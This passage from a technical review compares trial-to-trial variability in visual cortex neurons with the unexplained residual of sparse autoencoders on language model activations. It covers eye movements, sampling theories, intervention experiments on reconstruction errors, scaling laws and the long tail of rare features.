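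The signal variance in the formula is then too small, unlike in the case of running. In the neuron with 10 units of variance, the 4 units that repeat with the image on the screen might be fewer than half of those that depend on the image on the retina. If 8 units depended on the retinal image, only 2 would be left for everything else. A model that captured 3 units would then explain 37.5% of what it could have explained had it known the eye position. Correcting for eye movements therefore lowers both the estimate of noise and the scores of existing models.

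Ressmeyer, Rowley and colleagues (2026), in *Active sensing explains cortical variability and improves visual information*, extended this to marmosets that viewed repeated natural images. Fixational eye movements accounted for most of the variability in firing rates across repeats of the same image, and for nearly all the variability shared between neurons. Their model reproduced this mostly from the changing image on the retina, and adding the position and speed of the eyes as separate signals improved it little. The recordings come from the part of V1 that serves the centre of gaze, where small movements should matter most, so eye movements probably explain less of the variability elsewhere. These results also cover only firing rates, not the randomness of individual spikes around those rates.

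Image motion may also make neurons more reliable. According to *Animation of natural scene by virtual eye-movements evokes high precision*, V1 cells had better signal-to-noise ratios when natural scenes moved across the screen as eye movements would move them. The preparation excluded signals about the animal's own eye movements, so the improvement came from the stimulus. This resembles the result with injected current, where a fluctuating input produced more precise spikes than a constant one. A noise ceiling therefore depends on the set of stimuli as well as the neuron.

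Noise therefore accounts for at most the three quarters calculated above. Nobody has measured the face, the eyes, attention and the rest of the cortex in the same recording and then calculated how much activity remained unexplained. Adding up the separate results would count some effects twice, because an animal that becomes alert also moves its face and eyes.

### Variability as a representation of uncertainty

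On one theory, much of the remaining variability is part of the computation. An image is often compatible with several arrangements of objects and edges, so a visual system needs to represent how uncertain its interpretation is. Orbán, Berkes and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex*, propose that it does so by sampling, which makes its response vary. In their account, the activity of V1 at each moment corresponds to one possible interpretation, and the more probable an interpretation is, the more often its pattern of activity occurs.

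The theory assumes, as sparse coding does, that an image is a weighted sum of elementary features. It adds a contrast z that multiplies the sum:

image = z × (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) + noise.

Each b is a feature and each a is its strength. V1 starts with a prior, which is the probability of each combination of strengths before the image is seen. It combines the prior with the image to obtain the posterior, which is the probability of each combination given the image. Neurons then sample from the posterior. Orbán and colleagues treat the cells' membrane voltages as the samples, with a new independent sample about every 20 milliseconds.

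A version of the model with one feature shows why contrast should affect how much neurons vary. If the feature's strength a has a prior variance of 1 and the image noise has a variance of 1, the posterior variance at contrast z is 1/(1 + z²). It is 1 for a blank screen (z = 0), 0.5 at z = 1 and 0.1 at z = 3. Clear images leave less uncertainty, so neurons should vary less when contrast is high. Rotating an edge changes which strengths are probable but has little effect on how certain they are, so it should mainly change the average response.

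V1 behaves this way in recordings that Orbán and colleagues compared with their model. Variability dropped when an image appeared, both in anaesthetized animals and in awake macaques, and it dropped further with higher contrast, even after they corrected for changes in firing rate. Stimulus orientation affected voltage variance much less than contrast did. Orbán and colleagues set most of the model's parameters from the statistics of natural images, took one more from earlier work and fitted only three to neural data, so the agreement is more impressive than it would be with many free parameters.

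Farzmahdi, Kohn and Coen-Cagli (2025), in *Relating natural image statistics to patterns of response covariability*, predicted how enlarging an image should change the correlation between two neurons' responses. Features at the same place in an image usually belong to the same object, and their strengths depend on a common factor, such as the local contrast. Uncertainty about that factor makes neurons with overlapping receptive fields vary together. A larger image reduces the uncertainty, so their correlation should fall. Neurons with separate receptive fields more often respond to different objects, each with its own factor. A larger image reduces the variability that these neurons don't share, so their correlation should rise. In simulations with one example image, enlarging it changed the correlation from 0.96 to 0.78 for an overlapping pair and from 0.08 to 0.28 for a separated pair.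 Recordings from V1 in anaesthetized macaques confirmed both directions of change. However, the simulated 0.96 is much higher than the correlations usually found in V1, so the model matches the direction of the changes better than the size of the correlations.

If the theory is right, a noise ceiling misclassifies this variability as noise. A model that uses only the image still cannot predict which sample occurs on a given trial, and the sample counts in E. But the image determines how widely the samples vary, and the visual system uses that spread. A model could predict the spread perfectly for every image without increasing its explained variance, because that score is calculated only by comparing predictions with individual or average responses.

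The main objection to the sampling account is that other mechanisms could produce the same patterns. *The Dynamical Regime of Sensory Cortex* (Hennequin, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2018) accounts for patterns of noise variability, including its reduction by a stimulus, with a circuit that settles towards one stable state for each stimulus and need not represent uncertainty. Máté Lengyel is an author of both this paper and the sampling paper. The two accounts can be combined, since a sampling brain would need some circuit to do the sampling, but the existing data don't require sampling. In awake animals, eye movements could also account for much of the shared variability that sampling is meant to explain.

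The brain also has little time to estimate uncertainty during a fixation. At 20 milliseconds per sample, a 200-millisecond fixation yields ten independent samples. Ten samples from a normal distribution determine its standard deviation only to within about 25%, so a single neuron would give a rough idea of the uncertainty at best. Later areas could do better by pooling many neurons, but to show that the brain uses the spread of V1's activity, experiments would have to show that later areas respond to it.

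### Variability from imperfect inference

People and animals make different choices on repeated trials, and many models attribute this variability to noise in the brain. Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012) argue in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* that in complex tasks most of it comes from suboptimal inference, meaning that the brain doesn't combine the evidence in the best possible way.

Suppose two cues indicate the position of an object, with independent errors whose variances are 1 and 9. The best estimate weights the cues by 0.9 and 0.1, and its variance is 0.81 × 1 + 0.01 × 9 = 0.9. A brain that weights both cues equally gets a variance of 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 2.5, nearly three times as large, even though its calculation adds no noise. An experimenter who assumed that the brain weighted the cues correctly would wrongly attribute the extra 1.6 to internal noise.

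Errors of this kind are plausibly common, because real problems in vision are much harder than this one and a brain can only solve them approximately. Unlike in the sampling explanation, the variability here has no function. The mechanism resembles Carandini's threshold, where a fixed rule turns small differences in the input into larger differences in the output.

Suboptimal inference can only amplify variation that already exists, such as eye movements, random events in the photoreceptors or changes in attention. If two trials provide exactly the same input and the brain is in the same state, a deterministic calculation gives the same answer both times, however poor the approximation. The theory is also mainly about behaviour. Fluctuations in one V1 neuron may cancel out when the brain combines many neurons, so explaining why choices vary doesn't necessarily explain why spikes vary. To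 apply the theory to the unexplained activity in V1, researchers would have to know what V1 infers and then work out the best possible inference from its inputs.

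## What could count as noise in a deterministic network?

A trained language model has no trial-to-trial variability. Given the same text twice, it computes the same activation vector at every layer, apart from tiny rounding differences. A chatbot's answers to the same question can differ because, after the last layer, a program randomly draws each next word from the probabilities the model has computed. In Sahani and Linden's formula, the average response would vary exactly as much as a single response, so the noise variance would be zero and the noise ceiling 100%.

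Repeating an input therefore cannot show whether part of the residual is noise. An activation seems to vary randomly only if someone leaves out part of the input. The activation for the word "bank" depends on the words before it, so a researcher who recorded only that word would see unexplained variation, as V1 researchers do when they don't know exactly where the animal is looking. A sparse autoencoder avoids this problem because its input is the activation itself. Shi and colleagues use a single symbol for the residual, which they describe as "unmodeled structure or noise".

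### Three meanings of noise

Researchers who describe part of a network's residual as noise could mean that later layers ignore it. "Noise" has this meaning in the noise account, and an experimenter can test whether later layers ignore that part of the activation by changing it and checking whether the output changes.

"Noise" could also mean that the residual has no description shorter than itself. Training starts from random weights, and some of that randomness might survive as an arbitrary pattern that the network adds to each word's activation. The pattern would be the same every time, but the only way to describe it would be to list its numbers.

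Strictly speaking, activations are never incompressible in this way, because the network is itself a short description of them. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, has activation vectors with 768 entries. For 2 million words or pieces of words, one layer produces about 1.5 billion numbers, which a computer can regenerate from the text and the model's roughly 124 million weights. It is more useful to call variation incompressible if nothing shorter than the weights describes it. The network may still need such variation, since a model has to store every digit of a memorized phone number to repeat it, because the digits follow no rule.

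A third possibility is that the error comes from the autoencoder and tells us nothing about the network. Suppose an activation consists of a single feature with strength a, and the dictionary contains exactly the right direction. Training then chooses the coefficient z to minimize

(a − z)² + λz,

which is smallest at z = a − λ/2, or at zero if that value is negative. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 5 gets a coefficient of 4.5, and the other 0.5 goes into the residual. A feature of strength 0.4 gets a coefficient of zero, so all of it ends up in the residual even though the dictionary has its direction. Engels and colleagues postulate an "introduced error" of the autoencoder's own making to help explain why only about half of the error vector is linearly predictable from the activation.

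### Are reconstruction errors unusually harmful?

If later layers did not use the residual, replacing an activation h with its reconstruction ĥ would hardly change the model's output. Researchers usually measure this change with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. If a model gives two words a probability of 50% each, a shift to 57% and 43% produces a KL divergence of about 0.01.

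In 2024 Wes Gurnee made this replacement in the residual stream of GPT-2 small. The residual stream is the running total that every layer reads and adds to, and is not the residual of a feature model. For comparison, Gurnee also replaced h with a random point at the same distance from h as ĥ. Both replacements have the same squared error, so they leave the same fraction of variance unexplained. But the reconstruction changed the predictions 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, and shrinkage did not explain the difference. Gurnee called the errors pathological. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, write that the observation puzzled interpretability researchers.

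One explanation is that the autoencoder systematically leaves out things that matter to the network. Another is that the random point was too easy a comparison. A uniformly random change spreads equally over all 768 directions, whereas real activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. Suppose later layers respond to only 50 of the 768 directions. On average, a uniformly random change puts 50/768, or 6.5%, of its squared length into those 50, while an error that varies in the same directions as real activations might put half there. The autoencoder's error would then do far more damage than the random change, even if the autoencoder had left out nothing especially important to the network.

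Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) had already found, in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, that GPT-2's output was much less sensitive to changes in uniformly random directions than to changes in random directions with the same mean and covariance as real activations. They did not test autoencoder errors, but their result suggested that Gurnee's baseline was too weak.

Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's comparison with a better baseline. In earlier experiments, Heimersheim and Mendel had moved h towards another activation x. This was a flaw because moving along x − h partly erases h, which an autoencoder error need not do. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two unrelated activations, taken either from real text or from a random distribution with matching covariance.

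With this baseline, most of the gap closed. At layer 6, reconstructions and random changes of the same size had nearly the same effect on the predictions. The match varied considerably in other layers, so the gap did not close everywhere. Lee and Heimersheim also compared averages over many texts, and the pattern was less clear in individual examples.

Their result weakens the claim that autoencoders miss especially important parts of an activation, but it doesn't show that the residual is noise. If later layers ignored the residual, deleting it should have much less effect than a realistic random change of the same size. But at layer 6 the two effects were about equal, so the residual mattered roughly as much as its size would suggest.

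### Plateaus around real activations

Whether later layers ignore a change can also depend on its size. Heimersheim and Mendel found that real activations lie on plateaus, where rotating an activation in a random direction barely changes the predictions until the angle reaches about 40°. The predictions began to change immediately when they started from an artificial random activation instead. They suggest that a network in superposition has to suppress small errors because its overlapping features constantly interfere.

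The effect of removing the whole residual therefore need not equal the sum of the effects of removing its parts. For example, the output might change only when an activation moves by more than 10 units, and the residual might have two parts that each move the activation by 6 in the same direction. Removing either part alone doesn't change the output, so an experimenter who tests them separately would call both noise. Removing both moves the activation by 12 and changes the output.

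A reconstruction might also do harm because later layers handle unfamiliar vectors badly, regardless of how much information was lost. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes activations assembled from latents. Giving the latents realistic statistical and geometric properties made these activations more like real ones, but they still lacked the plateaus characteristic of real activations. If reconstructions also lack some of the protection that plateaus provide, then part of the damage in Gurnee's experiment came from substituting an unfamiliar vector, not from losing information.

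### Removing the error nodes

A more specific test is to remove the error while the model performs a task that researchers understand. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did this with the small language model Pythia-70M, which had to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". They trained autoencoders for the residual stream and for each layer's attention and feed-forward (MLP) outputs. The autoencoders left between 1% and 15% of the variance unexplained, and the circuits included this unexplained part as error nodes.

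To judge a circuit C, they set every node outside it to its average value over the data and measured how much of the model's performance was left. Writing m for the model's preference for one verb form over the other, the faithfulness of the circuit is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every node set to its average. If the full model scores 4, the averaged model 0 and the circuit 3, the faithfulness is 0.75.

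Marks and colleagues found that circuits of fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, as long as the circuits could include error nodes. When they removed the residual stream's error nodes, performance dropped severely, and adding more latents could not restore it to its earlier maximum. Removing the attention and MLP errors did less damage. This makes sense because an error in the residual stream affects the total of everything computed so far, while an error in one MLP affects only what that MLP adds. *RelP* (2025) reports the same pattern with a different method for finding circuits, but it used the same autoencoders, so the result does not show whether the errors of other dictionaries matter as much.

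Removal here means replacing the errors with their average, so the model kept the constant part of each error and lost only the variation between sentences. Its performance therefore depended on that variation, unless the unnatural combination of values itself disrupted the model. The errors alone were not enough, since removing just a few important latents eliminated performance even with every error left in place. Marks and colleagues also found that circuits built from better autoencoders generally relied less on error nodes, as one would expect if some of the errors contained features that a better autoencoder can learn.

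In an informal study posted on an online forum, researchers ran a similar test on Gemma-2 2B, a larger model from Google. The model had to continue phrases of the form "The girls that the assistants hate" with a verb that agrees with "girls". When the researchers removed the residual-stream errors at the last word in all but the final two layers, faithfulness fell to 0.13. Restoring about 25 important latents around layers 18 and 19 to their values from before the removal raised faithfulness to between 0.75 and 0.85. Much of the damage therefore passed through latents that the autoencoders capture but the model could no longer compute correctly.

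In the same study, replacing the errors with those from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number pushed the model towards the other verb form. The errors therefore probably contain information about whether the subject is singular or plural. If they only kept the activation looking natural, either sentence's errors would do that equally well, and the shift would be hard to explain.

The faithfulness score is unreliable for sentences where the model has little preference between the verb forms, because the denominator can be close to zero and the score can become very large or negative. After the researchers excluded such sentences, the average for a circuit of about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of the remaining sentences and failed almost completely on the others.

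### Information that a probe can read

The forum study also tested the errors with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from an activation. For statements such as "Bob: The city of Baku is in Azerbaijan", probes could recover properties such as who was speaking and whether the statement was true from the error alone. At first, probes seemed to work better on the error than on the complete activation, but this advantage disappeared with a better training method.

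A probe's success on an autoencoder's error is weak evidence about the network. If the autoencoder shrinks every coefficient by 8%, the error contains a copy of each captured feature at 8% of its strength. A linear probe can multiply this copy by a large weight and read the property almost as easily as from the original. The probe would therefore find structure in the error even if the autoencoder had missed no features. Later layers also may not use a property that a probe can read from an activation.

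### How much error does the autoencoder add?

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports the average ratio of reconstruction length to activation length in GPT-2 small. Excluding the first position in each text, which behaves unusually, the ratio for standard autoencoders was 0.98 at layer 2, 0.92 at layer 6 and 0.91 at layer 10.

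We can't determine how much of an autoencoder's error is shrinkage from the length of its reconstruction alone. Suppose the reconstruction ĥ is 0.92 times as long as h. If ĥ is h scaled down by 8%, the residual contains 0.08², or about 0.6%, of the squared length of h. If the autoencoder instead misses a component at right angles to ĥ and gets everything else right, the residual contains 1 − 0.92², or about 15%.

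Changing the autoencoder is more informative. Gated sparse autoencoders use one calculation to decide which latents are active and another to set their strength, and apply the sparsity penalty only to the first. According to Braun and colleagues, this design addresses shrinkage and also improves the trade-off between sparsity and the model's performance. It still leaves a residual, which shrinkage therefore cannot fully explain.

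Dead latents are another defect of the tool. About 44% of the 46,080 latents in one of Braun and colleagues' layer-6 dictionaries were dead, meaning they stayed inactive over 500,000 words or pieces of words. By that standard, a latent for something that occurs once in several million would probably count as dead. A lack of latents doesn't seem to have been the main problem, because increasing the dictionary to 76,800 made no noticeable difference to how well the model performed for a given number of active latents. Doubling the training data made no noticeable difference either.

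### High variance, little importance

The experiments so far remove the residual and measure the damage. Braun and colleagues instead trained autoencoders to preserve the model's output. Their end-to-end autoencoder inserts its reconstruction into the model and minimizes the KL divergence from the original predictions, plus a sparsity penalty. The loss has no term for reconstructing the activation.

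At layer 6, the end-to-end autoencoder used an average of 27.5 active latents per input, compared with 69.4 for a standard one that had nearly the same effect on the model's prediction loss. The end-to-end autoencoder's reconstructions were only 31% as long as the original activations. GPT-2 rescales activations before using them, so length matters less than direction, but this autoencoder also reproduced directions much less accurately than the standard one. One dictionary can therefore leave far more of an activation unexplained than another and have nearly the same effect on prediction loss.

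The original network may still use some of what the end-to-end autoencoder leaves out. The autoencoder's reconstructions led to quite different activations in later layers, so the model may have reached similar predictions through different computations. Training with a different random seed also produced quite different latents. Braun and colleagues therefore trained a second version to reproduce the later activations too. It needed 36.8 active latents, and its later activations were about as accurate as those of the standard autoencoder. Its reconstructions at layer 6 were still only 56% as long as the original activations. This result is better evidence that later layers ignore some of the variation, because the rest of the computation stayed closer to normal.

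At layer 10, Braun and colleagues found one such direction, the first principal component, along which the activations vary most. Most of this variation comes from the first position in a text, where the activations are enormous, with smaller outliers at the markers between texts. They replaced the activation's component in this direction with one from an unrelated text at every position after the first. The average KL divergence was 0.01, smaller than for any of the next 29 principal components.

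Their standard autoencoder nevertheless reconstructed this direction faithfully, as its training objective requires. A cluster of 593 latents, about 2% of its living latents, pointed partly away from the direction. The corresponding region of the improved end-to-end dictionary contained 2 latents. Some of the 593 were individually interpretable, so they may not all be wasted, but their meanings had no common theme.

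Reconstructing a large component lowers a standard autoencoder's error more than reconstructing a small one, even if the large component has no effect on the network's output and the small one determines it. In that case the noise is in the explained part, and the residual tends to contain small components whether or not they matter.

Anthropic has reported the reverse case, a small component with a large effect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes a set of representations in Claude called the J-space. They are smaller in magnitude than other representations, but Anthropic reports that they causally mediate Claude's performance on some tasks. For example, once "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still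 conversed normally but lost what they call higher-order cognitive functions.

The activity outside the J-space lets the model speak fluently, use correct grammar and recall simple facts, so it isn't noise. It isn't an autoencoder's residual either. We can conclude from this finding only that a component's size is a poor guide to its role. The finding also comes from the company that built the model.

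### Which kinds of noise remain possible?

For the small models that researchers have tested most directly, the intervention results rule out the strongest version of the noise account, in which later layers ignore the whole residual. Without the residual, GPT-2 small makes different predictions and Pythia-70M loses much of its ability to choose the right verb. Later layers do ignore some variation, as the layer-10 direction shows, and some of that variation probably ends up in the residual. The autoencoder must also add error wherever its penalty shrinks a coefficient, but the experiments do not separate this error from features the autoencoder has missed.

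The possibility that some of the variation is incompressible is still untested. Interventions can show that a network uses part of its activation, but not whether that part has a short description. A partial check is to train the same autoencoder on Gaussian random vectors, which contain no features, and see whether the error follows the same pattern.

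## Is the unexplained part made of many rare features?

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that most of a language model's features may be too rare for current methods to find. His team had used a sparse autoencoder to find 13 million features in Claude, including features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. But Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, so a complete dictionary would need at least a hundred times as many features, each much rarer in the training text.

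Olah notes that Claude knows who he is, yet the dictionaries were far from having a feature for him. He also suggests that a network may have features that only reproduce memorized text, and that these could be numerous and extremely rare. He thinks such features could be the vast majority, although less important because they are uncommon. Unless dictionary learning becomes far more efficient, features below a certain frequency may be impossible to find. Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

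The argument assumes that each thing a model knows about has its own feature, but we can't tell how many features a model has by counting what it knows. The assumption is doubtful for intersections. A city with 1,000 streets has thousands of them, but a model could represent any one by activating two street features together. The assumption is more plausible for a coffee shop, because the model has to attach facts about that particular shop to something.

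### Why dictionaries learn common features first

If the features that dictionaries miss are the rare ones, a feature's frequency should predict whether a dictionary contains it. According to Engels and colleagues, Templeton and colleagues found in 2024 that how often a concept occurred predicted whether an autoencoder learned it, for groups of concepts such as chemical elements, cities, animals and foods.

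The training objective explains why. If a feature is active on a share p of tokens (words or pieces of words) with strength a, leaving it out adds about p × a² to the average squared error. If all features are equally strong, including one that is active on a thousandth of tokens reduces the error as much as including a thousand that are each active on a millionth. A dictionary of limited width therefore fills up with common features.

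An autoencoder also has few examples of a rare feature to learn from. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. A feature active on one token in ten billion would have appeared about four times.

Gao and colleagues also measured how much text an autoencoder needs before its error stops improving. For GPT-4, the amount grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65, so a hundred times as many latents would need about 20 times as much text. Each latent would see a fifth as many examples on average. They point out that this trend can't continue indefinitely, since the number of examples per latent would approach zero.

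Wide dictionaries can also leave latents unused, or dead. Only 12 million of the 34 million latents in Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder were alive. Gao and colleagues reduced the dead share to 7% in their largest autoencoder by changing the starting weights and adding a term to the training loss.

### What happens when dictionaries get wider

If the residual consists only of rare features, the error should keep falling toward zero as dictionaries get wider. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−s), with s greater than 1, and all features have the same strength. A dictionary of the n most common features then leaves an error roughly proportional to n^(−(s−1)). With s = 1.3, every tenfold increase in width halves the error.

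Engels and colleagues measured the error for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, using autoencoders with about 60 active latents per token. Shi and colleagues give the fitted curve as

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317).

The second term behaves like a tail of rare features, but the constant doesn't depend on width. With 16,384 latents, the constant is 0.186 and the second term is 0.125, so the fraction of variance unexplained is 0.31. With about a million latents, the second term falls to 0.033 and the total to 0.22, so the part that width can remove shrinks from 40% of the unexplained variance to 15%. Increasing the number of latents another hundredfold, as Olah's estimate suggests, would only bring the total down to 0.194.

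Gao and colleagues found a similar constant in GPT-4. They had not been sure that there should be one, but including it made their curves fit substantially better. In their formula it depends on k, the number of latents active on each token, and equals

exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k),

which is about 0.20 for k = 32. By the same formula, an autoencoder with 16 million latents leaves 0.30 of the variance unexplained at this sparsity, and one with a hundred times as many would leave 0.25. What the widest autoencoder left out also mattered to the model. When Gao and colleagues inserted its reconstructions into GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

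A limit on active latents could itself produce a constant. If a token activates 100 features and the autoencoder may use only 32 latents, some error is likely to remain even when the dictionary contains every feature. The formula fits this idea, because the constant falls as k rises, but raising k from 32 to 128 lowers it only from 0.20 to 0.18. The limit therefore explains little of the constant, at least over the range where the formula holds.

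Engels and colleagues also found that a small autoencoder's error on a token predicted a larger one's error well, and that the same contexts remained difficult at every width. If widening an autoencoder only added rare features, the error should drop sharply on tokens where a new feature was active and stay the same elsewhere. Rare features alone could still explain these results if they tend to occur together. A passage full of technical terms might activate dozens of them, and a wider autoencoder would find only a few.

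### Noise that looks like a constant

Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on random Gaussian vectors to test whether unstructured noise in the activations could produce the constant. Shi and colleagues report that the error on these vectors scaled as dictionary width to the power −0.04, compared with −0.26 for activations of GPT-2 small. Making the dictionary ten times wider therefore removes about 9% of the error on Gaussian vectors and 45% of the error on real activations. Over trainable widths, the error from a Gaussian component would look almost constant.

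This control shows that noise could produce the constant, but not that it does, because anything that improves very slowly with width would look the same.

Part of the residual may come from the curvature of the data rather than from rare features or noise. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on 150 artificial data sets, each lying on a surface whose dimension and curvature they could set separately. Curvature governed how much error remained at the largest width, as expected if a dictionary has to approximate a curved surface with a few straight directions. In Gemma 2, the constants they fitted for different layers followed the order that this explanation predicts.

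### Is the constant a true floor?

The constant is the value a fitted curve approaches at infinite width, so nobody has observed it directly. The table compares the Gemma curve with a power law that lacks this constant and matches the curve at 16,384 and about one million latents.

| Latents | Power law plus constant | Power law alone |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 131,072 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
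| about 1 million | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| about 100 million | 0.19 | 0.15 |

In the middle of this range the curves differ by only about 0.01, but one levels off at 0.186 and the other falls towards zero. Engels and colleagues had to use the available autoencoders whose sparsity was closest to 60 active latents, so the autoencoders differed slightly in sparsity as well as width. Sparsity also affects the error, which makes the effect of width harder to isolate.

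Zaher and colleagues analysed 844 published autoencoders for all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. Most layers had autoencoders of only two widths, which is too few to tell whether there is a constant or a slow decline. Six layers in each model had three or more widths.

The constant is better understood as the error that today's methods leave at practical widths. No positive constant can be the limit for every possible autoencoder, because, as Gao and colleagues note, an infinitely wide one with one active latent per input could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for each possible activation. Such a dictionary would contain no information about the network's structure.

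For the same reason, a falling error doesn't prove that a wider dictionary has found more features. Suppose activations are spread evenly over a square and each latent stands for one point. With n points, the distance between neighbours is proportional to n^(−1/2), so the squared error is proportional to n^(−1). In d dimensions, it is proportional to n^(−2/d). With d = 6, the exponent is −0.33, close to the −0.317 measured in Gemma, although these evenly spread activations contain no features. The example isn't a model of Gemma's autoencoders, which use about 60 latents at once. But Zaher and colleagues also found that the dimension of their artificial surfaces determined how quickly the error fell with width.

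### Many features, little variance

Olah's estimate and the constant are compatible, because a huge number of features can account for very little variance.

Suppose 60 common features are active on each token, and the tail contains 1.3 billion features, a hundred times Olah's 13 million. If each rare feature is active on one token in a billion, an average of 1.3 of them are active per token. If all active features are equally strong, the rare ones account for about 2% of the variance, even though they make up 99% of all features. To account for 20%, about 15 of them would have to be active per token, which means each would occur on roughly one token in 90 million.

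The long-tail account of the residual can therefore be right only if an ordinary word activates many rare features together. This seems plausible for words in a paragraph about a particular street in San Francisco, but less so for the word "the" in a recipe.

The missing features could still matter where they occur. A list that explained 98% of the variance could be missing 99% of the features and fail on most questions about specific places and people.

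### New latents that are not new features

Wider dictionaries contain latents that narrower ones lack. Bussmann and colleagues (cited by Engels and colleagues) compared autoencoders of different sizes and found both new features and finer versions of old ones. Gao and colleagues tested whether single latents could detect 61 properties chosen in advance, such as the language of a text. Wider dictionaries generally did better, so at least some of the added latents are useful.

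Others may be artefacts of the training objective. Shi and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, who built data with only two features, each a round Gaussian cluster in 100 dimensions. A dictionary with 1,000 randomly constructed latents still scored better on the combined measure of reconstruction error and sparsity than the best possible dictionary with two latents. This was true for every sparsity penalty they tried up to about 7, and more data would not change it.

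Random latents help because they can capture some of the scatter within each cluster. A dictionary with two latents can point to the cluster centres but misses most of this scatter. In 100 dimensions, the best of 1,000 random directions typically covers about a tenth of the squared length of a random vector. An autoencoder trained on such data would appear to discover hundreds of rare features, none of which would correspond to anything in the process that generated the data.

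Makelov and colleagues saw similar splitting in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model has to work out who receives an object. One property in this task, which of two names comes first, has only two values, but the autoencoder spread it over at least ten latents. Each latent was active on a small set of prompts with no obvious common meaning, and the sets hardly overlapped. A researcher who didn't know the task might have counted the latents as ten rare features.

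Sparse autoencoders can also reconstruct real activations well using directions that carry little information. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) report in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that their autoencoders with nearly random directions explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for fully trained ones.

Adding latents can even make a dictionary slightly worse. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the Qwen3 models. When they replaced the outputs of attention layers with each dictionary's reconstructions, the wider dictionary preserved the model's performance less reliably at the same sparsity. They suggest that it may have split stable features into finer, less consistent pieces.

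### Tests with known features

Artificial data let researchers check directly which features an autoencoder has missed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test with 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once. In the version that imitates a long tail, the most common features were active on about 6% of samples and the rarest on about three in a million. Each autoencoder also had 3,200 latents, with an average of 20 active at once, so it had room for every feature.

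All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, while the fourth, a TopK autoencoder, recovered 43%. Korznikov and colleagues counted a feature as recovered if some latent pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of at least 0.8. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

A second version of the test made all features equally common. The TopK autoencoder then recovered 99.9% of them, so its drop to 43% in the long-tailed version is good evidence that rarity makes features harder to recover. The other three designs recovered almost nothing even with equal frequencies (one found 3 of the 3,200 features), so rarity cannot be the main cause of their failure.

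In this test, a feature's share of the variance is nearly proportional to its frequency. If the 57% of features that the TopK autoencoder missed were the rarest ones, they held less than 2% of the variance, but the autoencoder left 29% unexplained. Most of its residual must then have come from other mistakes, such as activating the wrong latents, giving them the wrong strength or learning their directions only roughly. The data had a long tail of rare features and no noise or dense computation, yet the tail made up only a small part of the residual.

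The mismatch is reversed in the other three designs. These autoencoders explained 71% of the variance, but the most common 8% of features hold only a little over half of it. Some of the explained variance must therefore have come from latents that matched no feature.

The test leaves out much of what real activations probably contain. Its features occur independently, while real features such as "San Francisco" and "California" often occur together. Its range of frequencies is also narrow, whereas the rare features Olah has in mind might occur less than once in a hundred million tokens. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built from similar artificial data, uses a power law for feature frequencies by default because concept frequencies in natural data follow one.

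Networks trained on board games have known contents. Shi and colleagues report that Karvonen and colleagues looked for properties of the board in a network trained on records of chess games. The best dictionaries scored 0.48 on a measure of whether single latents detect these properties, and linear probes scored 0.98. Almost every property could be read from the activations along a single direction, and many of the properties cannot be very rare, because pieces stand on the same squares in game after game. Dictionaries can evidently miss features for reasons other than rarity.

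### Long spectra in visual cortex

V1 researchers can examine how many dimensions a population's activity is spread over, although they cannot widen a dictionary and watch the error fall. They record many neurons at once and calculate the principal components of their activity. The first component is the pattern of activity across neurons that varies most between images, the second is the one that varies most among patterns at right angles to the first, and so on. *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* explains that the variances of successive components form the eigenspectrum.

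In 2019 Stringer and colleagues measured the eigenspectrum of about 10,000 neurons in mouse V1 responding to natural scenes. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that it followed a power law with an exponent close to one, so the variance of the n-th component was proportional to about 1/n. Stringer's method counts only variance that recurs when the same images are repeated, so the long spectrum isn't trial-to-trial noise. The 2019 result was in mice, and the later paper found a similar law in macaques, but it used only 166 neurons and cautions that its estimate of the exponent may not have converged. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* argues for a similar pattern in people, and that understanding the whole code requires looking beyond its leading dimensions.

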